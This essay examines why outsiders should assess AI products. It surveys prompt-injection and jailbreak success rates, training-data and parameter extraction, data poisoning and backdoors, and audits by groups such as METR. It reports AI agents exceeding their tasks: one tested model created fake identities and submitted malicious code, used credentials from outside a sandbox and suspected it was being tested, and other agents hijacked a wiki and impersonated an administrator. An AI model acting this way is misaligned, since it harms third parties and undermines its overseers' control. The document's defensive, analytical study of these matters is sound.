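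Someone who finds a flaw may need to tell both the AI developer, which can make the model harder to fool, and the firm that built the assistant, which can limit what a fooled model can do. But Microsoft ran the whole Copilot product and could repair it on its own.

### How often injections succeeded in 2026

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures for its Claude models. The figures below come from its own tests. VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported those for Opus 5. The safeguards in the last column are protections Anthropic adds around the model, such as a classifier that reviews risky actions.

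| Model | Setting | Success without added safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | Not needed |
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Graphical desktop, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 (May) | Web browser | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Opus 5 (July) | Web browser | 3.7% | 0% in 129 scenarios |

Whether an attack succeeds depends as much on the setting as on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack while writing code, but attacks usually succeeded eventually when it was operating a desktop.

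The number of attempts matters too. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k.

On the graphical desktop, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts, but the measured figure after 200 was only 78.6 percent. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some situations and almost never in others, a difference the average doesn't show.

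Comparisons between developers need a shared test. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs one with 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the July results. Against Opus 5, attacks succeeded 0.2 percent of the time on one attempt and 2.0 percent of the time within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 16.5 percent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

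Gray Swan has since published results in a public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 2.3 percent within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3 percent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open-weight models such as Nemotron, which anyone can download and run, generally did worse. The test has changed over time, so it isn't safe to compare these figures with July's.

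The best models are now quite hard to hijack, but an attacker can send the same email to 100,000 people at almost no cost. At a success rate of 0.2 percent, it would work on 200 of them. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

In a jailbreak, the user is usually the one trying to get past the safeguards. Refusal training and classifiers both rely on examples, so the model may answer a request in an unfamiliar form if it doesn't resemble those examples closely enough.

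A narrow jailbreak gets an answer to one request or a few similar ones. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need to find a new trick for each question. This matters most for tasks like building a weapon, which usually require answers to many questions.

In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. It collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques and combined them into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. A thousand of these combinations were random, and experts guided the rest.

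The search found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI also estimated the cost of finding one, which was about $58 for Grok, $278 for Gemini and more than $14,200 for Fable 5 and Sol. Cost is a useful measure because it indicates how many people could afford to try. However, the attacks all drew on published techniques, so the result doesn't show what a skilled person with a new idea could do to Fable 5 or Sol.

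Many safety tests send one message and record whether the model refuses. Cisco, the networking company, compared this with conversations in which the attacker keeps trying after a refusal. It tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single messages and 1,456 longer conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these figures, among others. (The headline says "prompt injection", but the tester was playing the user, so these were jailbreaks.)

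| Model | Success with one message | Success over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Attacks usually succeeded more often over several turns than in a single turn, though the opposite was true for Amazon's models. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3 to 43.5 percent. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) adds that the Cisco researchers found no public benchmark or model card that reported this kind of difference. A finder who leaves out one setting could easily send a report that the developer can't reproduce.

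Cisco tested the models without the protections that a finished product may add, and all of those models now have newer versions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has more recent results. In November 2026, a single jailbreak attempt got GPT-6.2 Astra to help with chemical weapons 1.4 percent of the time and with biological weapons 2.9 percent of the time. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7 and 6.2 percent.

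Gray Swan also held a public contest that month, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded with 2.8 percent of them. The success rate ranged from 0.3 percent for the most resistant model to 11.4 percent for the least resistant. About a quarter of the participants broke at least one model, so this skill isn't confined to a few specialists.

The developer of a hosted model can respond to a jailbreak within hours by adjusting a classifier, and can retrain the model later. But stricter safeguards block more legitimate work. Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and considers the new safeguards just as robust, which suggests that many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies people have already downloaded, and anyone who runs a copy can leave out the separate classifiers.

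Outsiders can help more if they know how the safeguards work. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the institute and its US counterpart look for weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems. Both companies gave AISI tools and details of their safeguards that they don't make public, so most finders have to work without them.

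### Extracting training data or the model itself

A model can reveal information that its developer meant to keep private. It may repeat passages it memorised from its training data, including people's contact details. Its answers also contain information about its parameters, the internal numbers that cost a great deal of money to produce.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that ChatGPT could be made to reveal training data it had memorised. OpenAI had trained it to answer like a helpful assistant, which mostly hid this data, but the researchers found a kind of prompt that made it stop answering this way and sometimes print the data word for word. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. They told OpenAI in August 2023 and published 90 days later. In the accompanying blog post, they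 warned that blocking this type of prompt would stop the exploit but leave the memorised data in the model.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) went after the parameters in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. To choose the next token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. It calculates these in its last step by multiplying a short internal list of *h* numbers by a large table, *W*:

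scores = W × (internal list).

A model's vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, so each answer involves 100,000 scores, but the model computes them all from only *h* numbers, perhaps a few thousand. The lists of scores from different answers can therefore vary in only *h* independent ways. Someone who sees enough of these lists can count those ways to find *h*, then work out the table that converts the *h* numbers into scores, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

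The researchers recovered the whole table for two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They also found *h* for GPT-3.5 Turbo but withheld the number at OpenAI's request. OpenAI and Google changed their programming interfaces in response. A limited repair was enough because the method depended on interface features that few customers needed. The researchers had obtained only one layer of each model and couldn't have rebuilt the rest from it.

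Developers now worry more about distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. The copier never learns the original's parameters but may end up with a model that behaves much like it. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic announced measures against distillation when it released Mythos 5.2. Outside disclosure can do little about distillation, because any useful answer can serve as a training example even if the product has no defect.

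### Data poisoning

Models learn from enormous collections of text and images. Much of this material comes from the open web, where anyone can publish. Data poisoning means planting material in such a collection to change how a future model behaves. The change may be a backdoor, a behavior that stays hidden until a particular phrase or image appears in the input.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined how an attacker might get material into training data. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, and each developer who uses one downloads the images anew. The owner of an address can change after the curators have checked it. The researchers calculated that for $60 someone could have controlled 0.01 percent of the images in either of two well-known collections. They told the curators and recommended publishing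 a digital fingerprint of every image, so that developers could discard any that had changed. However, harmless changes, such as resizing a picture, also alter the fingerprint.

An attacker may need to poison less than 0.01 percent of a model's training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of several sizes and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor in every one, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest. The backdoor merely made the models produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The same number of documents may not be enough to produce more dangerous behaviour in a leading model.

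An outsider who tests a finished model has little chance of finding a backdoor without knowing the phrase that triggers it. Outsiders are more useful earlier, when they can inspect public datasets and report weaknesses in how people assemble them. Curators can then repair the dataset, but this doesn't fix models already trained on it, which their developers may have to retrain.

### Harm without an attacker

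Some of the most widespread failures involve no attacker. One is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised bad ideas and encouraged angry or impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI then explained that it had begun to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training, which had weakened the influence of other rewards that kept sycophancy in check. Some of its testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users looked good, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release. Outsiders now measure sycophancy too. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0 percent on Gray Swan's test, where lower is better.

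Bad advice can be more dangerous than flattery. In its safety report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that the models had become worse in some respects at responding to people who talk about suicide and self-harm. It addressed this largely by changing the standing instructions on claude.ai, its own chat website, and planned to improve the training of later models. A firm that pays to use the model and writes its own instructions doesn't automatically get such a change. In tests of a later model, Opus 5, Anthropic found that it handled harmful requests better with claude.ai's safety instructions than without any.

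Models that act on their own can also harm people who never used them. In July 2026 AISI was testing how well Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the public version's safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. It created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026), though nobody had asked it to.

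The behaviour appeared in nine of 43 runs, so a tester who ran the exercise once would have had a 79 percent chance of missing it. A tester who ran it five times would still have had about a 31 percent chance of missing it. Outside finders often can't afford many long runs, and they may not be able to recreate the conditions.

Developers can reduce such behaviour through training. Anthropic later placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed test environment. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent. But Mythos 5.2 also expressed, more often than earlier models, a suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

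### How the classes compare

The ratings below are judgements based on these cases and assume a hosted product. Individual flaws can differ a good deal. Flaws in every class are harder to fix in open-weight models because old copies stay in use. A transferable flaw is one that also affects other developers' products, so telling only one vendor may leave many people exposed.

| Class | Reproducibility | Fixability | Transferability | Harm to people other than the user |
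|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bugs and unsafe model files | High: one demonstration is usually enough | High: the maintainer can patch the code | Medium: high if products share a library or file format | Low to high, depending on whose data the system holds |
| Indirect prompt injection | Medium: depends on the setting and number of attempts | Medium: the application can block a route, but the model stays confusable | High: the same pattern has appeared in many products | High if the assistant can reach other people's data or act for the user |
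| Narrow jailbreaks | Medium: may work only some of the time | Medium: easy to block one, hard to block every variation | Medium: safeguards differ | Usually low |
| Universal jailbreaks | High while the safeguards stay the same | Medium: may require new safeguards | Medium: some developers already block the known techniques | Potentially very high, as with help to build a weapon |
| Extraction of data or parameters | High until the interface changes | High for a particular method, low for memorised data and distillation | Medium: similar models and interfaces share the weakness | High if the data is personal, otherwise mostly a loss to the developer |
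| Data poisoning | Low unless the finder knows the trigger | Low after training, higher in the dataset | High among models trained on the same data | Unclear: depends on what the backdoor does |
| Harmful behaviour without an attacker | Low to medium: often needs many runs | Medium: instructions help quickly, retraining takes longer | Medium: developers use similar training methods | Low for most chatbots, high for agents that act in the world |

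## The argument that developers should not be the only assessors

Developers find and fix many flaws without anyone's help. They know their own products best, and they can run tests that nobody else can. The case for letting outsiders assess the products too rests on four claims:

1. A developer can't find every serious flaw in a product that people use in so many ways.
2. A developer has reasons to understate the flaws it does find.
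3. Users, buyers and governments rely on the developer's assessment and can't check it.
4. Outsiders do find flaws that insiders missed or took less seriously.

Anyone who accepts all four claims has good reason to want people outside the company to test AI products too, and to have a way to report what they find. The claims don't imply that outsiders are better testers than insiders, or that developers could then do less testing themselves. They also don't settle whether outsiders should see a model's parameters, or when someone who finds a flaw should publish it.

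An honest developer can still miss a flaw, so the argument doesn't depend on developers being dishonest. Even if outsiders found nothing new, they could confirm a developer's results for people who have no other way to check them.

### Too many uses for one team to test

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that a developer's safety team may be too small, and its members too alike, to represent users worldwide. The paper lists flaws that outside researchers found in AI products after release. Some researchers found weaknesses in languages for which models have little training text. Others removed models' safeguards without detection, using the services developers offer customers for retraining models.

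Red teaming means attacking a system, or playing its enemy, to find its weaknesses. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) note that most red teaming of AI still happens in English. Most of the employees who do it know little about law, history or the cultures of the people who will use the product.

Rare failures are a problem even for a large team. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of a million. A team that tests 10,000 conversations has only about a 1 percent chance of seeing it:

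1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01.

ChatGPT already had more than 100 million weekly users in 2023. If each had one conversation a week, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations would occur about 100 times a week.

The developer has the best chance of noticing those 100 cases, though, because it has the logs. It also has the model's parameters and can test a model long before release. An outsider usually sees only the finished product. If no answer appears, the outsider often can't tell whether the model refused, a separate filter blocked the request or the website cut the answer off. These advantages are a good reason to expect in-house teams to keep doing most of the testing.

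But access doesn't guarantee that someone looks in the right place. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months, although it had all the data needed to find it. Nobody outside the company had that data. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the gap affected the company's assessment of known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic revised its earlier rating.

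Developers can also share some of their access. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studies the abilities and risks of AI models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine internal models and other non-public information. METR wanted to know how likely AI agents working inside these companies were to act against their developers' wishes. Outsiders can therefore examine a model before release, but METR had this access because the four companies agreed to give it.

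Outsiders add most when they look where the developer doesn't. Suppose a developer's team would find 80 percent of a product's serious flaws, and an outside group with less time and access would find 30 percent. If one group's success with a flaw has no bearing on the other's, the share that both miss is

(1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.14.

Suppose a developer finds 80 percent of a product's flaws and an outside group finds 30 percent. If the outsiders are equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the developer found it, the undiscovered share falls from 20 to 14 percent. If they find only easy flaws that the developer also found, the share stays at 20 percent. If they concentrate on what the developer overlooked, it could fall to zero. An outside group can therefore find far fewer flaws than the in-house team and still be very useful, as long as it finds flaws the team missed.

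This is a problem for much current outside testing. Majumdar and colleagues complain that red teams of every kind concentrate on the model and neglect the application around it, the people who use it and the decisions that shaped it. They would start red teaming before anyone builds anything, by asking whether the task needs AI at all. An outsider who sends a chatbot another thousand harmful requests in English is probably repeating work the developer has done.

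### Reasons to understate a flaw, and reasons to admit it

A serious flaw can delay a release, worry customers and attract regulators. The people who judge a flaw's severity usually work for the company that would face these consequences, and some of them own part of it. Even if they are sincere, they may give the product the benefit of the doubt.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how this can happen without anyone hiding anything. In one section, the company argued that its model Opus 4.6 posed little risk of catastrophe through automating AI research. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found that the report didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had based its judgement of what the model could do mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to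 get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it. Anthropic prepared changes to the report in response.

OpenAI may have been slow to disclose an incident involving its own agents, programs in which a model acts by itself over many steps. In 2026 some of these agents took over an old German-language wiki and used its pages as a message board while working on their tasks. They also posed as one of the wiki's administrators, using an account name with a Cyrillic letter in place of a nearly identical Latin one. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before the public did. The delay alone doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted to hide the incident, since a company may need time to investigate, but it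 left the wiki's users with no way of knowing that they should look for damage.

However, a developer that hides a flaw takes a considerable risk. If the flaw becomes public, customers may stop trusting the company, and people harmed by the flaw may sue. A developer with a record of admitting problems is also easier to believe when it says a product is safe.

Anthropic's August report is good evidence for this view. Nobody outside the company would have known about the eleven-month gap if it had kept quiet. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, had expected little from these reports but changed his mind. He writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. But he is presuming that Anthropic hasn't silently left out the worst of it, which readers can't check, however candid the rest of the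 report is.

The threat of being sued can also discourage candour. If an employee writes down that a product has a dangerous flaw, a court may later read the note as proof that the company knew. Some companies will respond by fixing the flaw quickly, but others will search less thoroughly for flaws.

It isn't always obvious whether a developer would benefit from a higher or lower result. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026 while METR was measuring how much AI had sped up the company's research. A large speed-up might please investors but frighten regulators. An outside check is useful in either case, because a company's own estimate can be too high or too low.

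### METR's review of the August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in mid-August, assesses the dangers of the company's own models, including some it hadn't released. One chapter includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Another section covers AI that speeds up AI research, which would bring more capable models sooner and leave less time to find the flaws in each.

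Anthropic published one version of this report and gave METR a private one. In the public version, the company reported a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

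In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. It concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

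Anthropic's sentence about a factor of 2 may well have been true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the public wording left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was about it. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the omission.

METR published a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day. Four researchers spent about 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power, staff surveys and records of how much code people were writing. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic specialists met them often and helped to collect and analyse the data.

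The main measurement used an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training hadn't caused the change, and it attributed most of the current speed-up to AI.

Anthropic's own public estimates had already been rising. The two system cards in the table are documents the company released with new models, and their figures come from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

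| Where the estimate appeared | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August report, public version | Significant, but less than 2 |
| Anthropic's August report, private version | Just below 2, possibly more |
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model | About 1.7 |
| METR's November assessment | 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |

In August Anthropic was estimating how much *AI* sped up its research, while METR's 1.9 covers faster progress from every cause. If AI accounted for 60 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.5 times its old level, well short of 2. So the November measurement doesn't by itself show that Anthropic's August statement was wrong. METR's complaint about the August report is convincing mainly because of the numbers in Anthropic's private version.

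The staff surveys produced far larger numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The polls were informal, and METR considers such answers hard to interpret. An outsider who relied on them could have badly exaggerated the speed-up.

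Mowshowitz doubts that METR told anyone much that was new. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* he asks why people didn't believe them until METR confirmed it. One answer is that a company's claims about its own technology can sound like advertising. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team hadn't expected to find a large acceleration and that the data changed their minds. That made their confirmation useful to people who had discounted what the companies said.

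But they could not examine most of the evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risk that METR was worried about.

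McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, which makes it less likely that the missing pages would have contradicted them. Even so, most readers now had to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

OpenAI published its own research later in November. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), it contained richer data than METR's report on Anthropic. On a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. The two companies may differ, so neither result refutes the other. But an in-house study that includes its data can be easier to check than an outside study with its data removed.

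### Relying on results that nobody else can check

The email assistant firm in the earlier example rents its model from an AI developer. It can try the model on a few hundred emails, but it can't repeat the developer's tests for dangerous behaviour. Its customers can check even less, so both the firm and its customers depend on what the developer decides to publish.

In 2024 developers published little about their own assessments. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2023 assessment in which leading AI companies met on average only a quarter of the criteria for openness about how they enforced their policies and evaluated their models. No company had published an evaluation of its safeguards that others could reproduce. Developers now publish far more, such as Anthropic's 186-page report. But a longer report isn't necessarily easier to verify, and few buyers will read it.

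Governments can demand more than buyers can, and some already test AI models themselves. Britain's AISI, for example, works with Anthropic and OpenAI to help governments understand the risks better and to improve the companies' security. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, the US government asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. This allowed time to assess what the model could do, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July.

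A government institute is an outsider, so its work supports the case against leaving assessment to developers, but it may not be able to do the job without other outsiders. AISI describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so it depends partly on their goodwill. An institute concerned with national security will also have little time to assess a biased hiring model or an email assistant from a small firm. And when a government learns about a flaw, it may have good reasons not to tell the public, so buyers still wouldn't know about it.

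People often compare outside assessment of AI with financial auditing. Investors can't inspect a company's books, and its managers have reasons to make them look good, so an outside accountant examines them and publishes an opinion. The same reasoning supports outside assessment of AI. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues also draw on auditing to warn that letting a company choose its own auditor creates a conflict of interest.

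AI assessment differs from financial auditing in several ways. Accountants follow detailed rules about what to count and how, while AI assessors have nothing comparable. Anthropic could redact parts of METR's report, but a company can't redact its auditor's opinion. Auditors also check statements that managers have already made about a past year. METR's review of the August report was similar, since it compared a company's claims with the evidence for them. But the researchers who found EchoLeak, the flaw that leaked data from Microsoft's Copilot, were looking for something Microsoft didn't know about rather than checking claims, and Microsoft could change the product at any time.

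An AI developer could pass every audit of its published claims and still have an undiscovered flaw like EchoLeak in its product. Finding such flaws takes people who are free to choose what they test. Some of these people hold back because they fear losing their accounts or being sued.

### What outsiders find, and when they add little

Outsiders have found many kinds of flaws. Users caught the flattery in GPT-4o that OpenAI's evaluations had missed, and Cisco measured how much weaker some models were in longer conversations, which had not appeared in any public model card. Outside researchers have also re-tested published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and have broken many that had done well in their inventors' tests. In March 2026, METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents for misbehaviour, and in October it reported new vulnerabilities in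 OpenAI's equivalent.

Cases like these show that developers miss flaws, but not whether developers or outsiders find more. When an outsider finds a flaw, someone often writes an article about it, while a developer that fixes a flaw before release may never mention it. A fair comparison would need a list of all the flaws each side found in the same product, along with the time and access each had. Developers rarely publish such a list.

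METR, an outside organization, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, so an insider and an outsider have assessed the same models from much the same evidence. The reviews began with a trial in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models at the time posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful action that nobody had asked for. Anthropic published a review by its own staff alongside one by METR. METR's reviewers had seen both the full and public texts, and they judged the redactions justified on balance (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

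In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6. It found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but that some of the analysis was lacking, and Anthropic revised the report. METR's harsher review of the February report followed in May, and its review about understated acceleration in November. In that last review METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and it objected mostly to the reasoning, the wording and the failure to state uncertainty.

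METR's November review added little to what Anthropic's August report had said about the overall level of risk, but it added a good deal about how soon that level might change. However, the series covers only one developer and one reviewer, and Anthropic had invited the scrutiny, which a company with more to hide might not have done.

Reviewers are also limited by what the company provides. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. They could judge whether its argument made sense, but they couldn't check its facts. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither. The reviewers made some small changes after the company commented, including an improvement to part of their method. An outsider who refuses to talk to the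 developer would miss such corrections.

Outsiders can also be wrong. Curl's maintainers closed their bounty after too many worthless reports, and reviewers at the DEF CON trial sent most reports back at the first check. Even experts with excellent access can be misled for a while. During its study of Anthropic, METR changed its mind several times about what might prevent AI research from speeding up further, because it kept getting more detailed information. It said it still wasn't confident in the answer. If the study had ended after three weeks, METR might have published something quite different.

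Outsiders also have motives that can lead them to exaggerate or to choose targets that will attract attention. A young researcher can make a name by breaking a famous model. A security firm that publishes alarming figures may be hoping to sell protection, and a rival developer would be glad to see a competitor embarrassed. Fear can also distort what outsiders choose to study. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues report that some researchers study milder attacks than they otherwise would, because they don't know how companies will react to more serious ones.

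An outsider's motive matters more when their findings are hard to check. If someone reports that a particular email makes an assistant leak private data, the developer can test the claim by sending the email, so it doesn't matter whether the finder wanted money. METR's estimate of how fast research is moving at Anthropic is harder to check, because it involves judgement and most of the evidence is secret. Readers of that kind of assessment need to know who the assessors are and what they stand to gain.

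Outside testing can cause harm. AISI, not Anthropic, ran the exercise in which Mythos 5 affected real people. Confidential access creates a different danger, because attackers could steal whatever a developer shares with an assessor. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

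## How independent an outside assessment is

An assessor's independence depends on who chose them, who pays them, what they can see, and who controls what they publish. METR could study Anthropic's research only with the company's permission, and Anthropic then removed much of the evidence from the published report. Someone who finds a flaw in a chatbot at home needs no permission and can publish the whole finding, but sees far less than METR did. The table shows typical arrangements, though individual contracts differ.

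| Assessor | Who chooses them? | Who pays? | What can they see? | Who controls publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted red team | The developer | Usually the developer | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | The developer, which approves the text |
| Embedded evaluator, who works inside the company | The developer, which may also vet individual staff | Donors, the developer or the evaluator's own business | Internal models and records, within agreed limits | The evaluator, but the developer can have some material removed |
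| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | What the developer agrees to show, or what the law requires | The government, which may keep findings secret |
| Statutory auditor | Usually the developer, within legal limits | Usually the developer | The records that the audit covers | The law, which sets what the auditor must report |
| Customer | The customer | The customer | The product, the vendor's documents and any tests the contract allows | Often the vendor, through a confidentiality clause |
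| Uninvited researcher | Nobody | The researcher, an employer or a grant | The public product | The researcher, at some legal risk |

A statutory auditor is one that the law requires a company to hire. Illinois will require large AI developers to hire one from 2028. The row follows financial auditing practice.

Governments can gain access that no private assessor could demand. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, but it describes the means of access only as programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Draft rules are more specific. According to comments by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, the rules would cover a model's parameters, the infrastructure it runs on and every level of access the developer gives its own employees.

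### What a contracted assessor signs

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside assessors. The assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish to protect confidential information and check the facts. In one excerpt, "confidential information" includes the assessor's own work and the terms of the contract, so an assessor who signed it would need permission to tell readers what it had agreed to.

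Another excerpt is less restrictive. It lets researchers publish non-commercial work without approval if their results come from a publicly available version of the model, and it ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and it never makes payment depend on the result. This removes the most obvious incentive to flatter the company, but assessors may still hope for another contract.

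In return, those who tested GPT-5 for dangerous skills in biology and hacking could use versions with and without safeguards. Several groups could also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, to look for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming.

OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, by training it further. Few outside groups could run such large experiments, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its own. It changed its method after their comments and published its reasons for not adopting their other suggestions. The assessors could judge the experiments independently, but they depended on OpenAI for every result.

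### METR's six staff at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic began to offer much deeper access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. The METR employees still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

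Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that METR may publicly describe these redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

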